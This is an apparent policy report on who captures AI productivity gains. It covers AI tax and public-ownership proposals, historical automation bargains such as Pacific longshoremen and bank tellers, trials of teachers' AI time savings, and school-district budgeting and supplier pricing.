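Who would pay for a tax on AI depends on how much competition the taxed companies face. Companies that run open-weight models charge little more than their costs, so they would have to pass a token tax on to customers. Nvidia has a margin of about 75 percent and could absorb part of a tax on chips.

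A token tax is also hard to set in practice because prices are falling so fast. Suppose Congress set it at $1 per million tokens when a million tokens cost $4, a 25 percent tax. If the price fell fivefold in a year, to 80 cents, the tax would be more than the price. Setting the tax as a percentage of the price would avoid this, but then revenue would grow only if use grew faster than prices fell.

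### Public ownership

A government that taxes profits at 21 percent already has something like a 21 percent stake in every profitable company. Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why it might still want to own shares. First, a new Congress can cut a tax more easily than it can give away stock. Second, voters may see a dividend as something they own and a tax-funded benefit as charity. Third, companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits in order to make their shares more valuable, which would benefit the public if it owned some.

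Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most far-reaching version in June 2026. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a federal fund, without compensation. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a seven-member board, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would vote the shares. Sanders wants the board to be able to block decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

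The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

It is hard to see where the $350 billion would come from. The fund couldn't sell its stock, so it would depend on dividends, and Sanders has acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Private shareholders would own the other half of the stock and would normally receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Even Nvidia earns only about $260 billion a year at its latest pace. The government would also bear half of any fall in the companies' value because it would own half of the stock, although it wouldn't lose money it had put in. Sanders' office claims that the companies, not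 the government, would bear these losses.

Several people quoted by The Center Square, a news service, say the bill would weaken American AI companies and drive them abroad, though it has rules against moving overseas to avoid the tax. The bill may be unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in August that companies or shareholders could challenge the forced transfer in court, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

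Some AI companies favor a public stake. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. It also suggests, as Jackson and Kanik quote it, higher taxes on top investors' gains, on corporate income or on lasting returns from AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that paid its citizens from AI companies' dividends would have a reason to protect those companies. Sanders' bill forbids bailouts, but a later Congress could repeal the ban.

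Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts more weight on taxes, arguing in a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call that fast growth should provide the tax base for shared prosperity. He expects many people to need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. He suggests funding a universal basic income by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains, and mentions investment accounts for everyone as another option.

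Dynan and colleagues calculate that giving every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for one person, would cost more than $5 trillion. The Sanders fund's first dividend would pay for about 7 percent of that.

A smaller fund would be easier to set up. Korinek and Lockwood see public investment in AI companies as a kind of insurance, because it pays a lot only if AI changes the economy a lot. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could start with modest purchases of stock, or pass a law now that triggers purchases automatically if capital's share of income rises above a set level. Under their proposal, the government would pay for its shares, which avoids the constitutional problem but exposes taxpayers to losses.

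### Where the American proposals stand

None of these bills has become law. Roll Call wrote in June that Sanders' bill had little chance while Republicans controlled Congress. Wyden put forward his proposal as a bill in October, along with a separate bill to help displaced workers (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

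President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, saying in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" to the American public. IANS reports that nobody had published details of those talks as of July. Taxing AI is popular, at least in the abstract. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64 percent of voters in the most closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

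None of the federal bills is mainly for schools, though Sanders lists education among the things his fund could pay for. At the state level, Texas and New Mexico have had public wealth funds for decades and have used them mainly for education, according to Fortune (2026).

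## Four earlier productivity gains in services and who received them

Markets, bargaining and budget rules determine who first receives a productivity gain, before taxes divide it again. Four older cases show how: cargo handling on the Pacific coast, American bank branches, New York City's refuse trucks and the Australian public service.

### The Pacific docks

In the 1950s, the longshoremen who loaded and unloaded ships on the US Pacific coast still moved most cargo by hand. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won work rules to protect jobs. Eight men were assigned to the hold at each hatch, and usually four worked while the other four rested. Many loads could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. If cargo arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to unload it onto the dock and stack it on another pallet before it could go aboard.

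In 1960, the employers agreed to pay for relief from these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) cut the minimum number of men in the hold to four, ended the repeated handling, and let employers bring in machines as long as no individual's work became too heavy. In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million.

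The fund guaranteed longshoremen a minimum weekly income if the new methods left them short of work, but not if trade declined. It also paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and death and disability benefits. Only fully registered men qualified. The settlement barred layoffs due to automation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of their yearly payment.

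The early gains came partly from heavier work. By 1963, the union was complaining that employers had raised workloads without buying machines, and it demanded faster mechanization. In 1965, an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches, as Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) recounts.

Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, gives the employers' figures, in the dollars of each year:

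| | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons moved per hour of work | 0.84 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 24.4 million | 19.7 million | 12.0 million |
| Labor cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.31 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labor cost per ton | $4.94 | $4.85 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

Keesling calculated how many more hours the same cargo would have taken at the 1960 rate, and valued those hours at each year's labor cost. The savings came to about $4.1 billion by 1977. This figure overstates the employers' gain because it leaves out what they spent on cranes and new ships.

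The yearly figures imply that only about $130 million of those savings came before the first agreement ended in mid-1966. The $29 million fund was a little over a fifth of that. The rest of the savings came later, as productivity rose faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the sharpest rise, in the late 1960s, to shipping containers, which the 1960 negotiators hadn't discussed. Container traffic at West Coast ports grew from about half a million tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. Keesling also credits the end of the old work rules and a more stable workforce.

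Trade grew so fast in the early 1960s that much of the money for the income guarantee went unspent. At the end of 1966, the fund paid it out as a bonus of about $1,223 to each of 8,726 men. In contract talks in May 1966, the employers had offered *gainsharing*, an agreement that pays workers a stated part of the savings they help to make. The union would have received half of the wage costs saved by removing the remaining work rules. Instead, the two sides settled on higher wages and another fixed sum, $34.5 million over five years. The new agreement paid $13,000 to men who retired at 62 after 25 years, but it no longer guaranteed a weekly income.

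The fixed sum was a bad bargain for the longshoremen. By Keesling's method, labor savings from 1967 to 1971 came to more than $700 million, and half of that would have been ten times the new fund. However, the employers had offered to share only the savings from changes in work rules, and they might have refused to count savings from containers.

By 1971, containers had greatly reduced the available work, and the union went on strike for 134 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* describes the settlement, which guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week. The employers' liability for this guarantee was capped at $5.2 million a year.

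### Who gained from the containers

Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, measured how much of the gain the longshoremen kept. If their pay and benefits per hour had risen only as fast as prices, the labor cost of moving a ton would have fallen as fast as productivity rose. The table compares that predicted fall with the actual one, after inflation.

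| | Pacific, predicted | Pacific, actual | New York, predicted | New York, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 36% | 37% | 27% | 11% |
| 1966–1975 | 65% | 37% | 58% | 14% |
| 1960–1988 | 91% | 64% | 85% | 31% |

Pacific coast longshoremen got none of the productivity gain in the first years of container shipping. They then got nearly all of it for a while, since labor cost per ton was no lower in 1975 than in 1970 even though each hour of work moved over 80 percent more cargo. Over the full 28 years, higher productivity could have saved employers 91 cents of each dollar of labor cost. Employers saved 64 cents, and workers kept the other 27, or about 30 percent of the gain. In New York, where a different union had negotiated a guaranteed annual income, workers kept well over half of the gain.

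Shippers waited longer for their share. Freight and insurance on American imports fell from 10 percent of the goods' value in 1965 to 6.7 percent in 1973, but most of that drop came before containers were common in foreign trade. Freight costs then stayed flat while containers came into wide use. Bridgman blames weak competition. A single union contract covered every port on the Pacific coast, so a shipping line couldn't avoid it by switching to a nearby port, and building a new port was hardly practical. Costs fell faster from the late 1970s, as the men who qualified for the special payments retired and new workers didn't receive them.

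The longshoremen can't have been the only reason freight costs stayed flat. Ports had to buy cranes, shipping lines had to replace their fleets, and fuel prices jumped in the 1970s. Bridgman's accounts cover only labor.

The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. The union and the employers managed this by restricting hiring, so the people who lost were mostly those who never got a job on the docks. Meanwhile, the average earnings of fully registered longshoremen rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, an increase of about a fifth after inflation. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* puts average earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024.

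The agreement also divided the men on the docks. *B Men and Automation*, a critical account on the San Francisco history site FoundSF, says that partly registered "B men", casual workers and anyone who became a full member after 1960 helped to earn the fund's money but received none of it. *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, another critical account on the site, says that employers gave skilled equipment operators steady jobs at high pay while most men in the hiring hall were down to three days' work a week.

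### Bank tellers and cash machines

The first American cash machine began operating in 1969, and the machines became common over the next three decades. They took over much of a bank teller's routine work, such as handing out cash. Few tellers belonged to a union, so banks didn't have to negotiate over the machines or pay anyone to accept them.

In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. So for every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers in 1988, there were 143 branches with about 1,860 tellers in 2004. The added branches made up for about four-fifths of the teller jobs lost at existing ones.

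Nationally, teller jobs rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, according to *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) by David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The labor force grew much faster. Autor also points out that deregulation encouraged the new branches. States had been lifting their limits on branches for years, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to open them across state lines. Some of the new branches would have opened even if cash machines had not existed, which weakens the case as evidence that automation creates jobs to replace those it removes.

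Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards, but this didn't make the job well paid. Their median pay was about $24,000 in 2010, compared with about $34,000 for all workers.

Customers gained mainly in convenience, since they could get cash at night and often had a branch closer to home. The industry accounts of Boussemart and colleagues show no gain to customers from lower prices and attribute most of the surplus to bank profits. These accounts probably understate what customers received, because they don't put a value on having a closer branch. Banks could also charge for some of the convenience after 1996, when the main card networks let cash machine owners add a fee for other banks' customers.

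The rise in teller jobs ended when customers began banking online and then on their phones. The United States had nearly 100,000 bank branches in 2009 and fewer than 80,000 by 2023. The number of tellers fell from roughly 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000. Cash machines had encouraged banks to open branches by making them cheaper to run, but online and phone banking gave customers less reason to visit. Some branches also closed because of the financial crisis and bank mergers. The remaining tellers' median pay rose to almost $38,000 by 2023, about a tenth more than in 2010 after inflation.

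### New York's refuse trucks

For at least 30 years, three men worked on each New York City refuse truck and loaded it from the rear. In 1980, the city bought 250 trucks that loaded from the side and needed only two men. It planned to start using them in seven of its 59 sanitation districts, all in low-density parts of Staten Island and Queens.

The city argued that it could replace the old trucks without paying the workers more. City law let it choose its own equipment but made the effect on workload a matter for bargaining. The Uniformed Sanitationmen's Association said its members "are not Luddites" and had helped raise productivity before, but that they should be paid for extra effort and responsibility. By the union's figures, the city would save $13,000 a year for each man on a new truck, or $26,000 a truck. The union asked for half of the savings and wanted the money to count toward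 pensions.

The two sides took the dispute to an impasse panel, which recommends terms when a city and a union can't agree. The panel's only member, Matthew Kelly, found in *Opinion and Recommendations* that two men could run the new trucks more safely than three could run the old ones. The two men would have to load more, but no more than crews in comparable cities. Kelly recommended a bonus of $11 a shift, or $2,871 for a full year of 261 shifts.

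That is about 22 percent of the saving the union claimed, but Kelly based it on what other cities paid, not on a share of the saving. Every other city in the evidence that had cut its crews when it bought side-loading trucks paid the remaining workers an extra 5 to 24 percent of salary, though none paid as much as the union wanted. Kelly never ruled on whether the $13,000 was right.

The panel had to consider whether New York could afford the bonus, because the city was short of money and state law gave its ability to pay substantial weight. Kelly concluded that the savings would cover the bonus if each two-man truck replaced one three-man truck, and he made that a condition. If the city had instead replaced 100 three-man trucks with 150 two-man trucks, it would still have needed 300 workers on each shift and would also have owed each of them the $11 bonus.

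According to the union's figures, the two bonuses cost $5,742 a truck and left the city with about $20,000. Workers received the bonus only for shifts they worked on a two-man truck, and it counted toward their pensions only after two years.

By 2014 the bonus had grown to more than $40 a day, or about $8,300 a year, according to City Journal. The magazine, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, blamed outdated work rules for part of the city's high costs. Inflation alone would have raised $11 to about $30. The city was by then paying the bonus to workers who had never been part of a three-man crew.

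Even so, the city saved more than it paid in bonuses. The Citizens Budget Commission's *Getting the Fiscal Waste Out of Solid Waste Collection* (2014) put the average cost of a sanitation worker at about $154,000 in pay and benefits. Two bonuses of $8,300 each came to about 11 percent of what a third worker would have cost. That comparison overstates the city's savings, though, because by 2014 few cities would have considered putting three people on a truck.

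The Commission, a nonprofit that monitors the city's finances, criticized two other bonuses. One rewarded crews for collecting a target weight and the other for emptying the truck before the end of the shift. Both depended mostly on the route, and the city often paid the first even when crews missed the target. In HuffPost's *Managing New York City Garbage Is Exceptionally Expensive*, the Commission's president, Carol Kellermann, wrote that taxpayers got no extra productivity in exchange. Ending the two bonuses would have saved $4 million a year.

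The argument for paying the weight bonus anyway was that crews can't control how much people throw away. The union's contract protected the bonus as long as crews kept to the agreed routes. The city's sanitation commissioner, Kathryn Garcia, also defended the workforce, saying that trained people who do many different jobs naturally cost more than private refuse collectors.

The Commission didn't object to gainsharing itself. It recommended using more one-worker trucks, which would save $22 million a year. Doubling the driver's bonus on those trucks to $193 a shift would still leave $20 million in annual savings, and would give workers a reason to suggest where else the trucks could be used.

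### Australia's efficiency dividend

In 1987, the Australian government began cutting its agencies' budgets for running costs, such as salaries and rent, by a fixed percentage each year, and called the cut an efficiency dividend. It reasoned that competition makes private firms more productive every year, and that public agencies should be able to improve in the same way. The government deducted the expected savings from budgets in advance and left managers to find them.

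The rate began at 1.25 percent, fell to 1 percent in 1994, and returned to 1.25 percent in 2005. After that, governments that needed money found it easy to raise. With one-off additions, it reached 3.25 percent in 2008–09 and 4 percent in 2012–13, although nothing suggests that agencies' ability to save labor had grown as much. The rate was 2.5 percent in the mid-2010s and had fallen to 1 percent by 2022–23.

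The cuts compound, so after 20 years at 1.25 percent a year, an agency has 22 percent less money for the same work, before adjustments for rising prices. Those adjustments have often been smaller than the raises agencies agreed with their staff, so the real cut has often been larger.

The dividend takes the same percentage whether or not an agency becomes more productive. If an agency's productivity rises by 0.5 percent and the dividend is 1.25 percent, the government receives the whole gain, and the other 0.75 percent has to come from staff who work harder or from users who get less. The money goes into the general budget, where it may lower taxes or borrowing, or pay for something else.

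Small agencies have had the most trouble. A 1.25 percent cut takes $25 million from a department with a $2 billion budget, which can save that much by combining offices or replacing a computer system. The same cut takes $250,000 from an agency with a $20 million budget. That is equivalent to two to three jobs, and the agency may have only one person doing each job. Large departments can also win back money by proposing new programs, but courts and museums have few to propose.

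*The Efficiency Dividend and Small Agencies* (2008), a report by an Australian parliamentary committee, recommended exempting the first $50 million of an agency's budget from the efficiency dividend if the agency's running costs were below $150 million. A 2011 review by the finance department supported keeping the dividend.

The National Library of Australia is an example of how users can end up paying. After the government imposed an extra funding cut on cultural institutions, the library announced in 2016 that it would stop adding material from museums and universities to Trove, its free online search service, unless someone else paid for the work. Later that year, the government gave the library $16.4 million to keep Trove running.

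The dividend still has some merit. A foreign ministry's productivity is hard to measure, and its managers have little reason to volunteer savings. A small, predictable cut gives them a reason to, and lets them choose where to make it. The argument is much weaker for a cut of 4 percent, or for an agency that has already taken 20 years of cuts.

### Where the cases fail as guides to AI

Longshoremen and sanitation workers received a share because their employers wanted their agreement. Banks didn't need the tellers' agreement, and tellers got no comparable payment. Most people who use AI at work are in a position more like the tellers', since an employer can usually buy a subscription without asking its workers. This fits the Danish finding that chatbots saved time but didn't raise pay. Unionized public employees are in a better position when their contracts or the law require bargaining over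 workload.

The longshoremen's power is hard to copy. Ships had to use the ports, and one union worked in all of them, whereas a company that finds its accountants too expensive can send the work to another state or country. Dock employers could also recover the cost of a settlement from their customers, while a school district would have to raise its levy or cut something else. The union and the employers agreed on a fixed price for five years, and then containers changed what it was worth. AI changes faster than cargo handling did, so a fixed payment could soon be far too low, or too high if the promised savings never arrive.

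Banks opened more branches because they could win customers that way. A school district has little room to grow like this, because the number of children in its area limits its enrollment. It can give each pupil more help, but then the gain is better schooling, not money. Cash machines also did only part of a teller's job, and phones didn't threaten the rest until decades later. An AI tool that helps an employee this year may be able to do most of the job within a few years.

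New York's gain was unusually easy to count because each truck went out with one person fewer. AI tends to save a few minutes across many people's jobs, and it is hard to pay a bonus for a saving that doesn't show up in the budget. The city also bought its trucks outright, whereas a district usually rents its AI, so the supplier can raise the price after the district has promised part of the saving to its staff. By the union's figures, a supplier that charged an extra $20,000 a year for each truck would have taken almost all of the saving the city had left.

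The Australian rule avoids the counting problem by using an assumed rate of gain, but AI's gains are too uneven for a single rate. In the Danish survey, software developers saved 5.6 percent of their hours with chatbots, while teachers saved 0.7 percent. A 1.25 percent cut would leave an office of developers with most of its gain. In a school, the first year's cut would exceed what the teachers had saved, and it would be repeated the next year.

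## Whether time saved in a school district becomes money

A *time saving* is the hours a tool frees, whether or not spending falls. If AI helps a teacher plan lessons an hour faster, the district saves time but pays the same salary. A *cashable saving* lowers what an organization spends, so it can use the money for something else. If the district uses AI to translate letters to parents and stops paying an outside translator, the saving is cashable.

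Cashable and non-cashable savings can both be real gains, but only cashable savings can pay for a tax cut or a raise. So far, researchers have mostly measured teachers' time in schools.

### Trials of lesson planning

The best evidence comes from two randomized trials in England, both funded by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for research on teaching. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied 259 science teachers in 68 schools. It randomly assigned half of the schools to use ChatGPT when preparing science lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, and asked the other half to use no generative AI. The teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary for ten weeks. Over the last five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others, a saving of about 25 minutes,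 or 31 percent.

A panel of science teachers found no difference in quality between the two groups' lesson materials. Poet and Aston caution in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that few teachers sent in materials, and that those who did probably sent their best. Teachers said they mostly spent the saved time on other planning or teaching tasks, though some chose to work less.

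A newer trial tested Aila, a free AI lesson planner from Oak National Academy, a British public body that publishes lesson materials. Some 464 teachers of seven- to 11-year-olds took part in the fall of 2025, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than teachers without it. The comparison group could use any other AI tool, so the trial measured how much time Aila saved compared with whatever those teachers already had.

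The 49-minute saving is surprisingly large given how little the teachers used Aila. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that they used it for only about 7 percent of their lessons in an average week. A teacher who gives 25 lessons a week would have used Aila for fewer than two, so it would have to save nearly half an hour on each. With the same number of lessons, teachers in the comparison group would have spent an average of only eight minutes preparing each one. The result is possible because Aila is for planning lessons from scratch, which takes much longer than reusing old ones. But the trial asked both groups not to look for new materials on Oak's website, and only one group had Aila as a replacement. Some of the difference may come from comparison teachers losing a source they had relied on.

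Teachers used the AI tool less as each trial went on. In a 50-hour week, the savings come to 0.8 percent of a teacher's time with ChatGPT and 1.6 percent with Aila, compared with the 0.7 percent that Danish teachers reported.

### Why surveys find more

Teachers in American surveys report much larger savings. In a Gallup poll published by the Walton Family Foundation (2025), which funds education programs, teachers who used AI at least weekly said it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week, seven times the saving in the Aila trial.

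Only 32 percent of teachers used AI that often, however. If nobody else saved any time, the average for all teachers was 1.9 hours.

A Gallup survey from the summer of 2026 asked instead whether AI gave teachers more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59 percent of educators had used AI tools in the previous school year, and that 64 percent of the teachers using them said they gained such time. Together, those figures suggest that a little under two-fifths of all educators gained it. Utecht (2026), in *AI Gave Teachers Time Back. Who Gets to Keep It?*, reports that 13 percent of the AI users gained a lot more time, 51 percent gained somewhat more, 29 percent noticed no effect and 7 percent lost time. A teacher who moved an hour from paperwork to pupils would count as gaining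 time, even if they worked as long as before.

In a British poll of 1,033 teachers, half said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours, according to Kenney (2026) in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*. YouGov ran the poll for Bett, an education technology trade show. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* that 55 percent of the teachers who used AI still worked the same hours and 4 percent worked more.

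Surveys and trials produce different estimates partly because they count different people. Teachers who use AI every week are probably the ones it helps most, while a trial also counts those who try the tool twice and give up. Survey respondents also have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. They can easily remember that a worksheet took two minutes to generate and forget the 15 minutes they spent correcting it. A trial doesn't require this guess because it has a comparison group.

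The difference can be large even for a single tool, such as Aila. When Oak launched it, Booth reported in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant* that research with about 60 teachers put the saving at around three and a half hours a week. That is more than four times what the trial later found.

The trials probably miss some savings, though. Surveys can include grading, emails and reports, while the ChatGPT trial counted only preparation for two year groups' science lessons, about five hours of teaching a week. At the same rate, a teacher with 20 hours of lessons would save about an hour and 40 minutes a week. AI tools have also improved since 2024. The trials do share a weakness with the surveys, since teachers timed themselves and knew which group they were in.

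An average saving of one to two hours a week across all teachers is therefore more plausible than six hours. This is consistent with the trials when their results are scaled up to a full timetable, and with the Gallup figure when the average includes teachers who rarely use AI.

### Whether the teaching is as good

Saving time raises productivity only if the work is still as good. The English trials checked the lesson materials but not what pupils learned from them. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI teaching assistant to randomly chosen teachers at a chain of Turkish schools and measured the effect on their pupils. The pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 46th percentile. Average exam results didn't change, but pupils of the weaker teachers did worse.

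The experiment covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The researchers didn't watch any lessons, so they can't say why motivation fell. Sungu suspects that weaker teachers used what the AI produced without improving it.

Some slow tasks have a second purpose. An opinion article, THE Journal's *AI Can Save Educators Time. Here's What It Shouldn't Take Away* (2026), points out that a teacher who reads pupils' work learns what they have misunderstood. If AI does the grading, the teacher may gain an hour but lose that knowledge, and neither change would appear in the district's budget.

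### An invented district's accounts

A hypothetical district has 10,000 pupils, a budget of $160 million, and 650 teachers who each cost $100,000 a year in pay and benefits. AI saves 6 percent of the teachers' hours. It also takes over enough routine office work, such as processing invoices and enrollment forms, for the district to eliminate six office jobs that cost $70,000 each. The AI licenses cost $120,000 a year.

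| | Value on paper | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' time (6% of 650 posts, or 39 posts) | $3,900,000 | $0 |
| Six office posts | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| AI licenses | −$120,000 | −$120,000 |
| Total | $4,200,000 | $300,000 |

The district has $300,000 left, or $30 a pupil. That is about 0.2 percent of its budget and less than half the cost of a 1 percent raise for its teachers.

The time saved equals 39 teaching posts only when it is added up across all 650 teachers. Each teacher saves about three hours in a 50-hour week, much of it in the evening or between lessons. Every class still needs a teacher, so a school with 30 classes at 10 a.m. needs 30 teachers at that time.

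Six percent is also a generous assumption. If teachers saved only 1.6 percent of their time, as in the Aila trial, the value on paper would fall from $3.9 million to about $1 million. The district would still have $300,000 in cash, so the gap between trial and survey results barely affects its budget.

A district could turn some of the time teachers save into money by changing the timetable. High school teachers who spend less time on planning could each teach an extra class, and the school would need fewer teachers. But the remaining teachers would lose the time they had saved, and many union contracts limit how many classes they can teach. Elementary teachers usually have one class all day, so they can't take another. The district could also save money by making classes larger, but it could do that without AI.

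Time saved on office work is easier to turn into money because office workers don't have to be in a particular room at a particular time. But the savings come slowly if the district avoids layoffs. Suppose two of the six office workers leave at the start of each year and aren't replaced. After paying for the licenses, the district saves $20,000 in the first year, $160,000 in the second and $300,000 in the third.

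Training can cost more than the licenses. If teachers normally work 190 days a year, paying them for one extra day to learn the software costs the district about $342,000, which is more than a full year's cash saving.

Many districts haven't started using AI for operations, where it is most likely to reduce spending. *Nearly 1 in 3 District and School Leaders Skip AI for Operations* (Langreo, 2026) reports that communications is the most common operational use among those who have. Writing a newsletter faster is useful, but it rarely lets a district cut a job.

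### What auditors found in Britain

Governments have counted efficiency gains that didn't reduce spending. In 2004, after a review by Peter Gershon, the British government set a target of £21.5 billion in yearly efficiency gains by 2008. The National Audit Office (2006), which audits government spending for Parliament, noted that the target left out most investment costs and included gains that weren't cashable, so departments could count employees' saved time even if they spent no less.

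The National Audit Office's *The Efficiency Programme* (2007) checked the £13.3 billion in efficiency gains that departments had reported by then. It examined the five largest projects, worth £4.1 billion, and used a random sample of 20 others to estimate how reliable the remaining £9.2 billion was.

| The auditors' judgment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly represents the gains made | £3.5 billion | 26% |
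| Represents a gain, but the measurement is uncertain | £6.7 billion | 51% |
| Gain not yet shown, or figure may be substantially wrong | £3.1 billion | 23% |

The National Audit Office accepted that the middle group represented real efficiency, and 20 projects are a small sample from which to judge £9.2 billion, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of the savings were false. But because the program counted time savings, even the gains in the top row weren't necessarily money anyone could spend.

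British officials still had trouble with savings figures years later. The National Audit Office's *Cabinet Office functional savings* (2023) records that the government's internal auditors made 21 recommendations that year for improving how officials report another set of savings.

Under rules like Gershon's, the invented district could report a gain of $4.2 million, 14 times the cash it has. The time teachers save won't lower any line of next year's budget, so a school board can guard against this kind of overstatement by asking which lines will be lower, and by how much.

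### Broward County

Broward County Public Schools in Florida, which has about 235,000 pupils and nearly 15,000 teachers, bought 20,000 licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Falling enrollment had contributed to a budget shortfall of more than $90 million. Most of the available figures come from a Microsoft customer story, a kind of advertisement (Microsoft, 2026). The district's teachers report saving six to seven hours a week.

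Microsoft doesn't explain how the district measured this or how many teachers it asked. If all 15,000 saved six and a half hours a week, that would equal the work of about 2,400 people on a 40-hour week. At $60,000 per person, that work would be worth $146 million a year, far more than the shortfall. Yet Microsoft doesn't claim that the district saved any money on teachers' pay.

The projected savings are in the cost of running the buildings. Broward spends $55 million a year on utilities and more than $80 million on maintenance labor. It worked with the software company Willow, which built a digital model of the campuses and used past data to find waste. The district expects to save $40 million to $50 million over five years. That is $8 million to $10 million a year, or about a tenth of the shortfall.

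Microsoft says these savings are part of the district's plan for funding Copilot. At Microsoft's education list price of $18 a month per user, 20,000 licenses would cost $4.3 million a year, although a customer of Broward's size may pay less. At that price, about half of the projected savings on buildings would go toward a tool that mainly saves time. The district may reasonably think the time is worth it. But it could save the money on its buildings without buying Copilot, so the building savings shouldn't count as a return on the licenses.

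Independent figures are scarce. Bloomberg reporter Erin Hudson said Broward had saved $12 million so far that year, but she attributed the number to district officials. She also said the district was using AI to analyze overtime. Cutting overtime would save money, since the district pays for those hours separately, so any part of the $12 million that came from overtime could be the best evidence of real savings in Broward. An auditor would have to confirm this by comparing overtime spending before and after the district began using AI, and allowing for the fall in enrollment, which might have reduced overtime anyway.

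The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial in English colleges between February and May 2027 that may provide better evidence on Copilot's time savings. It will test whether a short guide to Copilot helps teachers plan faster. The comparison group can also use AI, so the trial will measure the guide's effect more than Copilot's.

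### How the supplier takes a share

The hypothetical district saves $420,000 before paying its AI supplier $120,000, or 29 percent of the saving. The supplier's share can grow once the district has cut the office positions and depends on the software.

Many AI tools for schools start out free. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025 and offered it free to American schoolteachers until June 2027. Google has included its Gemini chatbot in school accounts at no extra charge. Bloomberg says no company yet dominates the market for AI in schools, so suppliers have a reason to give their products away while they compete for users.

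A free offer can be a good deal if the district plans for when it ends. Google gave schools and universities unlimited online storage, then announced in 2021 that it would cap each institution at 100 terabytes. Most schools were under the cap, but those above it had to delete files, move them or pay.

Moving to another supplier costs money, and the current supplier can charge extra because of that. The most it can charge without losing a well-informed customer is

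p + s/n

where p is a rival's yearly price for an equally good product, s is the one-time cost of switching and n is the number of years over which the district would use the new product. Suppose a rival also charges $120,000, but retraining staff and moving records would cost $150,000, and the new contract would last three years. The current supplier can then charge up to $170,000. The district's cash saving falls from $300,000 to $250,000, even though the software is no better.

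Broward school district officials told La Roche Pietri (2025), in *'AI can be used for good'*, that they compared several AI tools and chose Copilot partly because the district already used Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. That was sensible, since Copilot connects to those programs automatically. But leaving Copilot will cost more as the district connects more of its work to it.

Suppliers can also gain when their costs fall. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, builds them on Anthropic's models. If the models a toolmaker uses become 80 percent cheaper and its license price stays the same, the toolmaker keeps the difference until competition or a contract renewal forces the price down. A long fixed-price contract protects a district from increases but also stops it from benefiting when AI gets cheaper. A better contract would limit yearly increases, let the district leave each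 year, and require the supplier to return the district's records in a form that other software can read.

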